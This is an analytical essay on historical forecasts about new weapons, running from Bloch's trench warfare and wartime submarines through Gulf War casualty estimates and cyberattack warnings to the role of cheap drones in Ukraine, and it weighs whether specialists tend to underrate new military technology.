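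In the Newport games, officers faced an opponent who fought back, and they could repeat the games with different assumptions. Advocates of the knock-out blow mostly imagined what the attacker would do and assumed the defenders would do little except panic. Games do not guarantee good judgement, however. Japanese officers treated the results of their games as evidence, according to CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*. During a 1942 rehearsal for the Battle of Midway, an umpire ruled that American bombers had sunk two Japanese carriers, but a senior admiral reduced the damage. Japan lost four carriers in the actual battle.

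Pyke (2016) finds that American intelligence accurately assessed Japan's weak industry and strategic position but misjudged its tactics and technology, which added to the shock of the early defeats. American experts underrated Japanese aircraft while British experts overrated German bombers, so raising both estimates would have improved only the American one.

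## Other weapons whose effects were over- or underrated

Two cases, nuclear weapons and bombers, are too few to show whether specialists usually err in one direction, and other cases include errors in both. Before 1914 most soldiers underrated the firepower of entrenched defenders, and admirals underrated the submarine. In 1990 American analysts predicted far more American casualties in the Gulf War than occurred. By contrast, writers between the world wars overrated gas, which they expected to decide the next war, and officials have long warned of a crippling cyberattack that has not come.

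### Jan Bloch and the trenches

Jan Bloch, a Polish banker who became an important figure in Russia's railways, had no military career, but in 1898 he published six volumes on the future of war. An English abridgement, *Is War Now Impossible?*, followed in 1899. According to History Today's *The Man Who Predicted the Great War*, Bloch thought attackers could no longer cross the last few hundred yards of open ground, because soldiers now had smokeless rifles that had a range of two miles or more and could fire half a dozen shots without reloading. Armies would therefore dig in, and "the spade will be as indispensable to a soldier as his rifle". He expected that neither side would be able to win decisively, so the war would go on until one of them was exhausted.

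In June 1901 Bloch put this case to British officers at the Royal United Service Institution in London. He drew on Britain's ongoing war against the Boers in South Africa, where four months of shelling at Ladysmith had killed or wounded only about 250 of the entrenched defenders.

Some officers replied simply out of loyalty to their own branch of the army. Colonel Graves complained that Bloch had "wiped the floor with us cavalry" and insisted that cavalry had a great future. Other replies were more thoughtful. Colonel Downing of the artillery said that guns didn't have to kill the defenders, only stop them firing while the infantry advanced. The chairman, Major General Maurice, agreed that shutting men up "like rats in a hole" was about as good as killing them.

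The officers had known for decades that the last 500 yards were deadly, and they thought more artillery was the answer. Bloch had not foreseen indirect fire, in which heavy guns hit targets their crews cannot see, so many gunners discounted his warnings. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 then seemed to prove him wrong. A British artillery captain wrote in 1906 that the offensive had always succeeded in that war. But Basil Liddell Hart, a leading military writer after the First World War, thought it had plainly shown what machine guns and trenches would do.

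Prewar field regulations told commanders to go round the side of a prepared position, because a frontal attack would probably fail. But Bloch said that in a war between the great European powers, the trenches would cover the whole front and leave no side to go round, as happened on the western front by the end of 1914. A few officers had also seen the danger. Émile Mayer, a French captain, asked as early as 1890 whether the advantage was passing to the defence. Colonel Grouard wanted France to let its enemy attack first, but France attacked in 1914 and suffered very heavy losses.

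Bloch was right about the effect of the weapons but wrong about the risk of war. He concluded that governments would not fight a war that was bound to destroy them. The Spectator, reviewing the book in 1899, noted that he set aside "frontier brawls" and meant a struggle for life and death between great nations. That kind of war began in 1914. His defenders could say that by "impossible" he meant only ruinous, in which case he was right but had not predicted whether war would come.

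Admiral Fremantle, one of Bloch's critics in London, did better on this point. He observed that huge casualties had never stopped wars before, and he doubted that any new weapon would end them unless it could destroy whole armies at once. A government that trusted Bloch on this point because he understood trenches would have been badly surprised.

### Submarines and merchant ships

Arthur Conan Doyle had warned naval officers and newspaper editors about submarines for some time before he wrote a story about them. In "Danger!", which the *Strand Magazine* published in July 1914, eight submarines from a small country called Norland sink the ships, including neutral ones, that bring Britain its food. Britain is close to starvation within weeks and makes peace.

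The magazine printed the story with the opinions of naval experts, seven of them retired admirals (Price, 1996, *Danger! Conan Doyle and the Submarine*). Admiral Domville found it "more like one of Jules Verne's stories than any other I know". Admiral Penrose Fitzgerald did not think any civilised nation would torpedo unarmed merchant ships. Another respondent expected that a captain who tried it would be shot by his own side. However, the BBC's *Arthur Conan Doyle's eerie vision of the future of war* quotes the naval historian Arnold White, who agreed that food imports were the British Empire's weak point.

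The admirals had some reason for doubt. A submarine had sunk an enemy ship only once, in 1864, during the American Civil War. Under the accepted rules, a warship could stop and search a merchant ship, but was supposed to take it into port rather than sink it. A submarine had too few men to sail a captured ship home and no room for the captured crew. The experts concluded that submarines would attack only warships, though they could as easily have concluded that a navy in trouble would ignore the rules.

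Germany did so in February 1915, when it declared the waters around Britain a war zone. That May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing 1,198 people, 128 of them American. The outcry made Germany hold back for a time, but in February 1917 it resumed attacking all shipping bound for Britain. By April, Price writes, submarines were sinking one in four of the ships that entered the zone, and Britain had about six weeks of food left. The British navy then began escorting merchant ships in convoys, and the danger receded.

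Conan Doyle's story exaggerated as well, since eight submarines could not have blockaded Britain, let alone in a few weeks. He had been more careful in an article of February 1913, where he wrote that he could not imagine submarines cutting off most of the country's supplies but was sure they would raise prices and cause hardship. That forecast was closer to what happened than either the story or the admirals' replies.

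The admirals knew what a torpedo would do to a steamer but misjudged what an enemy government would be willing to do. Knowledge of German politics might have helped them more than knowledge of engines. The case therefore only partly supports the complaint of AI-focused analysts.

Professional sailors also disagreed about submarines. In the summer of 1914 Admiral Sir Percy Scott, an authority on naval gunnery, argued that submarines had made battleships obsolete. The Press' *Opinions of Experts* (1914) reports the replies. Fred Jane, a well-known writer on navies, thought submarines were too slow, and too low in the water for their crews to see over the waves. Others recalled "a similar cry" when torpedoes were invented. Submarines sank some battleships in the war that followed, but they achieved little at Jutland in 1916, the war's largest naval battle, and battleships remained at the centre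 of the main fleets. For that war at least, those who doubted Scott were closer to the truth than those who doubted Conan Doyle.

### Casualty forecasts for the Gulf War

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, officials and scholars tried to predict how many Americans would be killed or wounded in driving Iraqi forces out. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collects many of these predictions, and the Seattle Times' *Prophets And Losses* (1991) adds details. The figures for actual combat losses come from the Los Angeles Times (1991).

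| Forecaster | Date | Killed and wounded | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs and National Security Council, as reported in the press | September 1990 | 20,000–30,000 | not given |
| Barry Posen, political scientist | November 1990 | 4,000–10,000 | 1,000 in the milder case |
| Joshua Epstein, Brookings Institution | December 1990 | 3,344–16,059 | 1,049–4,136 |
| Medical staff of the US command | December 1990 | 20,000 | 7,000 |
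| Trevor Dupuy, retired colonel | 1990 | up to 15,000 | at least 1,300 |
| John Mearsheimer, political scientist | January 1991 | not given | under 1,000 |
| US Army Personnel Command | February 1991 | 20,000 in five days | not given |
| **Actual American combat losses** | | **504** | **147** |

Even Epstein's lowest figure was more than six times too high, and the Army's last forecast, made days before the ground attack, was about forty times too high. Mearsheimer did best, predicting that the coalition would win within a week because he thought its troops were much better than Iraq's. He used no computer model, and like the others he failed to foresee the long air campaign.

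Posen took his rates from the Allied campaign in Normandy in 1944 and Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973. This is the kind of reasoning from past cases that AI-focused analysts distrust, and here it failed badly. According to Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, the coalition lost 240 dead out of 795,000 troops, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in 1967, when Israel won one of the most one-sided victories of the century. (Aschenbrenner's figure of 292 dead is higher, probably because it includes accidents.)

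Some of the forecasts are weaker evidence than they look. The earliest official estimates probably assumed a frontal attack by a much smaller force. Fear of such losses helped to persuade the government to send more troops and go round the Iraqi flank, so the forecasts may have helped to prevent the losses they predicted. Edward Luttwak, a strategist who had told the Senate that thousands of Americans would die in a ground invasion, said afterwards that he had never meant to give his real forecast. He said he had wanted the government to rely on air power and, "as an advocate", made forecasts only when they served his case. Epstein blamed his model's inputs, saying that he had modelled a war but the Iraqis had not fought one.

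It is also uncertain how much of the error came from underrating technology. John Mueller (1995), in *The Perfect Enemy*, attributes the result far more to poor Iraqi morale and leadership than to precise American weapons. (He is not Karl Mueller, who wrote about AGI and preventive war.) He thinks most Iraqi soldiers had little intention of fighting and that they numbered far fewer than the 545,000 the American military claimed. A study for the US Air Force put the number at no more than 336,000. In January 1991, Mueller himself had warned that the Iraqis might hold out house by house in Kuwait City.

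Biddle agrees that technology alone cannot explain the result, but he disputes the claim that the Iraqis would not fight. Although the conscripts at the border gave up quickly, the elite Republican Guard kept fighting and even counterattacked. Its divisions and the others that resisted the main American advance still had at least 600 tanks, more than the German army had in Normandy in July 1944. In one engagement, 9 American tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. Yet the US Marines, most of whose tanks dated from the 1960s, lost fewer tanks than the Army did with its newest model.

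He concludes that new weapons let the coalition punish Iraqi mistakes with extraordinary efficiency. He thinks an enemy that made fewer mistakes would probably have inflicted as many casualties as forecast, or more. If so, the forecasters underrated the weapons and overrated the Iraqi troops, and the two errors compounded each other.

### Officers who expected precision warfare

Some specialists had predicted this change in warfare. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, said in 1984 that new technology would make conventional weapons at least ten times as destructive, bringing them close to weapons of mass destruction. The Soviets had in mind what they called a "reconnaissance-strike complex", which CSBA's *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* describes as a combination of guided missiles, wide-area sensors, and automated command.

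In *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War*, FitzGerald (1986) traces Ogarkov's reasoning through eight years of his writings. Ogarkov thought both superpowers had so many nuclear weapons that neither could disarm the other, and that any limited use of them would end in total war. He therefore considered nuclear weapons less useful for fighting and new conventional weapons more important. He warned that "stagnation" in military thinking could have the most severe consequences. He lost his post in September 1984 but kept publishing the same views.

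The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small unit that studies long-term military competition, had been following the Soviet writings since the 1970s. Its director, Andrew Marshall, recalls this in his foreword to *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002). He writes that the United States was building the new weapons, but Soviet theorists thought hardest about the weapons' effects. In the mid-1980s, a group he co-chaired told the government to expect major change in warfare within twenty years. The office's full study came out only in July 1992, more than a year after the war.

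Marshall was looking back and had reason to present his office well, but Ogarkov's statements date from years before the war. Neither man made a forecast precise enough to score against the casualty figures. Their statements do show that people inside two military establishments could recognise a large change early, though they were less successful at getting others to act on it. According to Anderson's *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, Army planners in the Gulf based their estimates on existing doctrine for large land battles and overestimated the losses and the length of the war.

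### Poison gas

Gas injured hundreds of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and many people afterwards expected aircraft to attack cities with it. Douhet included it in his calculations. J. F. C. Fuller, a British officer who had planned tank attacks during the war and later praised Bloch's foresight, suggested in 1923 that 500 aircraft dropping small mustard-gas bombs on London might cause 200,000 minor casualties and throw the city into panic within half an hour. The British government took the danger seriously enough to hand out tens of millions of gas masks.

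The main powers had stocks of gas when they entered the Second World War or soon after, but they did not bomb each other's cities with it. Each side could have retaliated, and generals had never much liked a weapon that depended on the wind. Fuller's forecast was therefore never properly tested. The raids on London with explosive and incendiary bombs caused far less panic than experts had expected, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that he exaggerated.

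The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 1991, when American commentators presumed that Iraq, which had used chemical weapons before, would use them the moment the ground war began. It did not, and the Seattle Times reported that nobody could work out why. Dupuy, whose casualty forecast was much too high, had correctly predicted that Iraq would not use chemical weapons, because he thought they would be more trouble for the Iraqis than for the Americans.

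International rules forbade both gas attacks and the sinking of unarmed merchant ships without warning. The admirals of 1914 wrongly expected submarine crews to obey the rules, while those who expected gas attacks on London wrongly assumed the rules would be broken. Experts could not have learned from studying either weapon whether the rules would hold.

### A cyber Pearl Harbor

Warnings of cyber war go back to the 1990s. The most famous came from the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta (2012), in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, a speech to business executives in New York. In remarks quoted by Security Magazine, he said a cyberattack by a state or an extremist group could be as destructive as September 11, "virtually paralyze the nation" and amount to a "cyber Pearl Harbor". He gave no date or probability. He had access to secret intelligence, but he was also trying to persuade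 companies to accept a larger military role in protecting them.

Eight months earlier, Thomas Rid's *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) had answered two decades of such warnings. Rid, a scholar of war and technology, held that an act of war has to be potentially lethal, force an opponent to do something and serve a political purpose. He went through the known cyberattacks and argued that cyber war had never happened, was not happening and was unlikely to happen. The attacks included Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian machines for enriching uranium, which looked to many people like the start of cyber war. According to a summary in Wilson Quarterly (2012), Rid replied that Stuxnet showed how hard such attacks were becoming, since its makers needed superb intelligence about one particular site and probably a great deal of money.

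At the end of 2026 the record still favours Rid, even after years of war in Ukraine. But his definition of war makes his claim easier to defend. An attack that cut off a country's electricity and banking for a week might not count as war by his standard, but would be close to what Panetta feared.

Rid has been right so far, but his reasons may not continue to hold. Stuxnet required rare and expensive skills, and AI is making many of them cheap. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expects AI to affect hacking earlier and more strongly than most other fields, because computers can generate the data it trains on. He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, and asked how better AI would change each of them. His preliminary assessment is that AI would help attackers in some ways and defenders in others.

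### Counting the errors

The table puts these cases beside the main errors about nuclear weapons and air power.

| Weapon | Prediction | Outcome | Judgement | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenched firepower | British officers, 1901: artillery would get attackers through | Stalemate on the western front | Effect | Underrated |
| Entrenched firepower | Bloch, banker, 1898: great-power war had become impossible | War in 1914 | War risk | Underrated |
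| Submarines | Retired admirals, 1914: no civilised navy would sink unarmed merchant ships | Germany did, and Britain ran short of food | Effect | Underrated |
| Gas | Fuller, army officer, 1923: gas bombs could throw London into panic | Neither side used gas on cities | Effect | Overrated, but untested |
| Bombers | British officials, 1937: 600,000 dead in 60 days | About 60,000 in the whole war | Effect | Overrated |
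| Nuclear weapons | Groves, general, 1945: Soviet bomb in about 20 years | Four years | Arrival | Underrated |
| Nuclear weapons | Snow, novelist and scientist, 1960: some bombs certain to go off within ten years | None did, in war or by accident | War risk | Overrated |
| Precision weapons | Army planners, 1991: 20,000 American casualties in five days | 504 in the whole war | Effect | Underrated, along with Iraqi weakness overrated |
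| Cyberattack | Panetta, defence secretary, 2012: an attack could paralyse the country | None by the end of 2026 | Effect | Overrated so far |

The effects of weapons were underrated in three cases and overrated in three. The two errors about the risk of war were also in opposite directions, and neither came from a security specialist. The table therefore provides very little evidence on whether specialists underestimate the chance of war.

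The even split on effects may itself be misleading, because these cases are not a random sample. People remember Bloch because he was right and officers argued with him in print. They remember "Danger!" because the admirals' comments appeared a few weeks before the war that refuted them. If Germany had kept to the rules at sea, few people besides Conan Doyle enthusiasts would know the story, and the comments would look sensible.

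Failed predictions of revolution are easier to forget than mistaken dismissals. The experts who answered Percy Scott in 1914 still remembered the earlier excitement about torpedoes, but few people outside naval history do now. Suppose enthusiasts call 100 new weapons revolutionary, specialists dismiss all 100 claims, and 10 of the weapons turn out to be revolutionary. The specialists were right 90 times, but someone who collects famous mistakes will find only the other 10 and conclude that specialists always underrate new technology.

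The bias favors cases of overrating as well as underrating. Historians remember the fear of the bomber because it influenced policy at Munich. They are most likely to forget cases in which a specialist correctly predicted that a new weapon would matter somewhat.

In a fair test, researchers would choose the technologies before looking at how they turned out. For example, they could list every new weapon discussed at the Royal United Service Institution in 1901 and record what specialists and outsiders predicted for each. Judges who did not know which group had made a prediction would then score it. Collections of scored forecasts come closer to this than case histories do. The test would still have gaps, because many predictions are too vague to score and some weapons, like gas in 1939, are never used as forecasters expected. It would also have to weigh errors by their consequences, since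 one missed revolution can do more harm than several false alarms.

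## Predictions about drones and their record in Ukraine

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, specialists had argued for years about how drones would affect war. Some expected a revolution, while others expected air defences to shoot most drones down. The war has tested both views, largely with small, cheap drones that armies use up by the million and that neither group had discussed much.

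### Before the invasion

In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan defeated Armenia in a six-week war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that both claimed. Azerbaijan's Turkish and Israeli drones destroyed tanks and guns on camera, and some observers called them a "magic bullet". A German military institute concluded that Germany's forces "would have hardly stood a chance" against an enemy equipped like Azerbaijan. Agnes Callamard and James Rogers, who wanted a treaty to control drones, predicted that these weapons would soon "help decide the fate of nations".

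In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Calcara, Gilli and colleagues collected these statements and disagreed with them. They argued that air warfare since the 1960s has been a contest between hiding and finding, because modern weapons can usually destroy whatever they detect. Like manned aircraft, drones need jamming, decoys and skilled crews to survive, and poor armies lack these. They therefore expected that drones would not favour attackers, make weak states a match for strong ones, or end close combat.

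They tested these expectations on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. In Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan had the drones, but it was also the stronger side and had extensive Turkish help, and Armenia had left its air defences in exposed positions. Azerbaijan won the most important battle, for the town of Shusha, largely without drones. About 400 of its special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines, then fought at close range in fog that kept the drones from helping. They also mentioned Ukraine, warning that drones alone would not make up for inferiority in conventional forces.

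The 2022 article appeared shortly after the invasion began, but the same scholars had already questioned the drone revolution in August 2021, in *Stabilità politica e instabilità militare*. Two of them had made a similar case in 2016 in *Why concerns over drone proliferation are overblown*, published in The Diplomat. A footnote to the 2022 article limited the study to large drones that fly for many hours at medium altitude and weigh more than 600 kilograms at take-off. The study therefore did not cover the drones that now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, which weigh a few kilograms.

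### How the drone war developed

Large drones came first. In the opening weeks of the war, Ukraine's Turkish-made TB2s, the type made famous by the war in Nagorno-Karabakh, hit Russian columns that had little working air defence. Once the Russians had organised their defences, TB2s could rarely survive near the front. By July 2022, the sceptics had cited Ukraine as further support for their view in *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology*.

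From 2023 both armies turned to first-person-view (FPV) drones, which developed from hobbyists' racing drones. The pilot wears goggles showing video from the drone's camera and flies the drone into the target, usually with a small explosive charge attached. Ukraine bought so many partly because it was short of other weapons. Watling (2025), of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, visited Ukrainian units repeatedly before writing *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*. He writes that after Ukraine's 2023 offensive failed and politics in Washington interrupted American aid, Ukraine put its effort into a weapon that worked and that it could make itself.

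Each side then tried to cut the radio link between the other's drones and their pilots. Jamming can stop radio-controlled drones from operating across a whole area, but it also disrupts the jamming side's own drones, and Watling found that poor coordination could make an operation fail. One way to avoid jamming, which Russia adopted especially widely, was to connect the drone to its pilot with a thin optical fibre that unwinds in flight. The fibre carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio link to jam, though the enemy can still find and kill the pilot.

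Both sides also send larger drones far behind the front. Russia's are mostly based on the Iranian Shahed, and it has recently launched almost 1,000 in a night. Shooting down a cheap drone with an expensive missile costs the defender more than the attacker, so Ukraine built interceptor drones. Justin Bronk of RUSI told Breaking Defense (2026) that helicopters and propeller aircraft armed with machine guns were another affordable defence. Russia then introduced faster, jet-powered drones. In December 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said his forces were shooting down 80% of them (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). He called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation".

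Ukraine's own long-range drones have a much lower success rate. Only about 10% reach their targets, according to RUSI research reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, and Ukraine may need to send more than 100 along one route to exhaust the defences around an important site. Yet Plichta, in *Precise mass in action*, finds that these attacks imposed severe costs on Russia between June 2022 and January 2025. The sceptics correctly predicted that air defences would stop most drones, but they gave less thought to drones so cheap that an attacker could lose nine out of ten and still benefit overall.

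Autonomy has advanced more slowly. Some FPV drones have "pixel lock", software that keeps the drone heading for a target if the video link fails in the last moments. A weapons officer told Watling that his pilots would never use it while they had video, because against most targets it caused "a massive reduction in effectiveness". It works better against objects with a regular outline, such as antennas. In April 2026, Zagorodnyuk still considered fully autonomous weapons immature (*The New Revolution in Military Affairs*). In *Ukraine's Drone War*, Kasapoğlu describes the fighting that year as a battle at machine speed, "dictated by algorithms". But he is describing the whole system of drones, data and commanders, and software can speed up the choice of targets while people still fly the drones.

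### How many drones, and how deadly

People were sceptical when Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, promised that the country would make a million drones a year. In July 2026 he said that Ukraine was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, puts production in 2025 at 4 million.

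Output could have more than doubled between the two. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that deliveries through the ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025, which is a rise of about 270%, not the 370% in the headline. All these numbers come from Ukrainian officials or a former minister, and they count tiny FPV drones together with aircraft that fly hundreds of kilometres. The total is almost certainly in the millions, but Zelensky's 10 million could be a peak production rate rather than a year's actual output.

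The available figures for Russia are for drones used. Katola (2026), in *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours*, also reports that the daily number passed 10,000 on one day in October. At 8,836 a day, Russia would use about 3.2 million a year, but the daily counts were made during a battle, and the pace varies with the weather.

Estimates of the share of casualties caused by drones have risen quickly. The Reset's *Drone Wars* says that artillery caused 90% of battlefield casualties in summer 2023, and that eighteen months later drones caused 70% to 80%. The Kyiv Independent gave about 80% in 2026. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, another former Ukrainian defence minister, claimed that drones carried out 95% of strikes. That figure isn't comparable with the others, because many strikes injure nobody.

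A rough check suggests somebody may be overcounting. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026), from a Ukrainian military news agency, claims that drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russians by late October. At that pace they would cause about 367,000 casualties over the year. Euromaidan Press projects roughly 390,000 Russian casualties from all causes in 2026, which would put the drones' share at 94%. Either drones now cause well over 80% of Russian losses, or one of the totals is wrong. Drone crews also film their attacks, so they can claim a casualty more easily than gunners can. Equipment claims have a similar problem. Ukrainian analysts told Watling that drones had destroyed only about half as many Russian guns as Ukraine publicly claimed, because the Russians recovered and repaired many that were damaged.

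Drones have partly replaced artillery, so even a correct percentage would not show how much deadlier they have made the war. According to Euromaidan Press, Russian casualties rose from 253,000 in 2023 to 430,000 in 2024, when Ukraine began mass-producing FPV drones, but Russia was also on the offensive that year. Casualties fell slightly to 418,000 in 2025, but the share of casualties who were killed kept rising, from about a quarter in 2022 to 44% in 2025. Drones may be part of the reason, because they make it dangerous to evacuate the wounded.

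The depth of the deadly zone depends on what counts as deadly:

| Measure | Distance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Where most FPV kills happen | Within 3 km of Ukraine's forward positions | Watling, 2025 |
| Where vehicles can hardly move | Within 15 km of the front | CSIS, after a visit in October 2025 |
| Where drones pose a raised risk to anyone | 15–25 km from the front | ISW, June 2026 |
| Belt in which Ukraine systematically targets Russian forces | About 30 km | Watling, 2025 |
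| Where both sides have withdrawn to | 20–50 km behind the front | Meduza, May 2026 |

These estimates come from Watling's fieldwork, CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, *Ukraine's Intermediate Range Strike Campaign* (2026) by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, and *Panic in the rear* (2026) by the Russian exile news site Meduza. They are approximate, and the front differs from place to place, but they all indicate that an army can no longer gather tanks and trucks a few kilometres behind the line and expect them to survive. Infantry now walk the last 10 to 15 kilometres to their positions. Ukrainian reconnaissance found only 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometres of the entire front between 1 and 24 August 2025, compared with 470 on the southern part alone in May 2023.

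### Revolution or adaptation?

Stephen Biddle had attributed the one-sided Gulf War to Iraqi mistakes as well as American weapons. He made the main case for continuity in Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), arguing that some of the tools were new but most of the results were not. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half their tanks in a year and a half, but in 1943 Germany lost 113% of the tanks it had at the start of the year. Britain lost 98% of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918, and few people concluded that the tank was obsolete.

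He made a similar comparison for artillery. Assuming that artillery caused 85% of Russian casualties, he calculated that Ukraine's gunners, with drones finding their targets, had inflicted about eight casualties per hundred rounds. Gunners inflicted about two in the First World War and three in the Second, so he saw a slow and steady rise. He attributed the slow pace to armies spreading out, hiding and developing countermeasures, which cancel much of a new weapon's effect.

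Later evidence supports that explanation. Biddle noted in 2023 that Russia had begun jamming the satellite guidance of American-supplied GMLRS rockets. Militarnyi reports that the share of these rockets hitting their targets fell from nearly 70% in 2022 to about 30% in 2023 and 2024, and was often about 8% in 2025.

His numbers have held up less well. Within about eighteen months artillery no longer caused most casualties, so a trend in casualties per shell missed the main change. Tank losses can mislead too, because an army that stops sending tanks forward will lose fewer of them. *Evolution Not Revolution* (Center for a New American Security, February 2024) also called drones evolutionary, partly because most were small, flown by people, and not widely networked. Mass production of drones was just getting under way at the time.

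Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, calls the change "precise mass". For decades, armed forces had to choose between many inaccurate weapons and a few accurate, expensive ones. Cheap electronics and commercial manufacturing now let them have many accurate weapons. Horowitz's claim concerns what weapons cost and how many an army can afford to lose, and Biddle's figures do not contradict it.

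Zagorodnyuk goes further and considers drones a military revolution, which he thinks occurs when established methods stop working. He gives two examples. Commanders used to gather forces for a breakthrough, but drones now find and hit them before they reach the enemy. Control of the air used to protect troops on the ground, but an air force can control high altitudes while thousands of small drones still fly below. He rejects the idea that drones are only a poor country's substitute for aircraft, pointing out that Iran has used them against American bases and Gulf states with advanced defences. He also thinks drones currently favour defenders, whereas earlier revolutions generally helped attackers.

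Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who has invested in military drones, made a bolder claim in October 2024. He told a conference in Saudi Arabia that the US Army should give away its stored tanks and buy drones instead. Watling's fieldwork does not support this. Ukrainian brigade commanders still want tanks, a few at a time, to clear enemy positions and draw fire away from the infantry. A suitably modified tank can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with repairable damage. Artillery also keeps working in bad weather and under heavy jamming, when FPV drones do not. Officers in Ukraine's drone regiments told Watling that they would use drones far more efficiently if they had more of other weapons.

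Biddle and Zagorodnyuk disagree partly because they measure different things. The front has moved slowly since late 2023, much as it did in the First World War, so little has changed on that measure, but how soldiers move, hide, eat and reach a hospital has changed enormously. Their disagreement would be substantive if Zagorodnyuk held that drones caused the stalemate. That claim is doubtful, because Ukraine's 2023 offensive failed while artillery still caused most of the casualties. An article in War on the Rocks argues that drones have mainly substituted for weapons the two armies lacked, producing a stalemate but not yet a new way of war.

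It is also uncertain how long defenders will keep their advantage. In *Ukraine's Intermediate Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks*, ISW judges large-scale manoeuvre extremely difficult but not impossible. Some of the best Ukrainian units now spend several days cutting off a small sector and destroying its drone teams before they send in infantry and armour. They reportedly lose 5% to 10% of the attacking force, compared with up to 50% in failed attacks by other methods, though Watling got these figures from only two commanders. In December 2026 Drapatyi said that Ukraine's losses had fallen by 25% in four months while it was attacking on two fronts (Fenbert 2026, *Ukraine's military losses fell by 25% over past 4 months*). If he is right, attackers may be adapting, as Biddle would expect.

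### Who foresaw cheap drones

T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine colonel, came closest to predicting the role of drones in Ukraine. In 2013 he warned that America's enemies could buy useful drones, and in 2016 he argued that "small, smart, and cheap" weapons would make a force built on a few very expensive ones unaffordable. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, predicted swarms of cooperating robots in a 2014 report. Both were security specialists writing years before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

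Horowitz and Sarah Kreps, who later wrote about AGI, had been more cautious. In 2016, they and a colleague judged that the drones of the time were too vulnerable to modern air defences to be much use against a capable state, which was a fair description of the large drones of 2016. According to Calcara and colleagues, Kreps had changed her mind by 2021 about how well air defences could cope with drones. Horowitz became a leading advocate of precise mass once the technology had changed.

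| Prediction | What happened in Ukraine | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts, 2020–21: drones like Azerbaijan's would get past air defences | Air defences drove large drones from the front in 2022 | Overrated |
| Calcara and colleagues, 2022: drones would not favour attackers | They have mostly helped defenders | None so far |
| Calcara and colleagues, 2022: drones would not make up for a weaker army on their own | Ukraine has slowed Russia greatly, but with Western weapons as well | Hard to score |
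| Calcara and colleagues, 2022: drones would need costly support | True of large drones, much less so of FPV drones | Underrated small drones |
| Hammes, 2016: cheap weapons in large numbers would challenge expensive ones | Both armies use millions of cheap drones | None on this point |
| Hammes, 2016: even insurgents would be able to strike across oceans | No sign of this in Ukraine or elsewhere | Overrated so far |
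| Scharre, 2014: swarms of cooperating robots | Mass came first, and people still fly most drones | Too early |
| Doubters of Zelensky's pledge of a million drones a year | Several million in 2025 | Underrated |

Hardly any of these predictions had a date or a number, so the verdicts are generous to everyone. The sceptics' main mistake was to generalise too far. They studied the drones used in recent wars carefully and drew sound conclusions about them, but then advised governments to be cautious about restructuring their forces around cheap, small weapons in general. They did add that their findings covered only the current generation of drones and that technology was changing rapidly. Anyone who read only the title of their article would have been unprepared for the fighting in 2024, as would anyone who believed the enthusiasts and bought large drones.

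### Why experts expected a quick Russian victory

Specialists made a much larger error about the war's first weeks, and it had little to do with new technology. Western intelligence agencies had correctly warned of the attack, but many analysts expected Ukraine to collapse. *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a CSIS study by Cohen and O'Brien (2024), examines why. Their article *How Defense Experts Got Ukraine Wrong* (2024) recounts that prominent analysts, many of them political scientists who specialised in the Russian military, confidently predicted that Russia would defeat Ukraine within weeks.

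According to the study, analysts wrongly assumed that Russia had successfully modernised its forces, that it would control the air, and that Ukraine could not resist for long. Because of these assumptions, Western governments at first hesitated to send Ukraine important weapons.

Specialists made this error partly because they gave technology too much weight. They could list Russia's new aircraft and missiles but knew much less about whether its troops could use them together or how hard Ukrainians would fight. Cohen and O'Brien point out that if professional soldiers with sophisticated technology always beat motivated opponents, the United States might have done better in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Forecasters had also overestimated a large army in the Gulf War.

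Better forecasts of drones would not have corrected the mistaken expectation that Kyiv would fall in March 2022. Ukraine stopped the Russian advance on the city with infantry, artillery and anti-tank missiles, helped by poor Russian planning and a modest number of drones. First-person-view (FPV) drones became important a year or more later, so an analyst who had foreseen them perfectly could still have made the same error.

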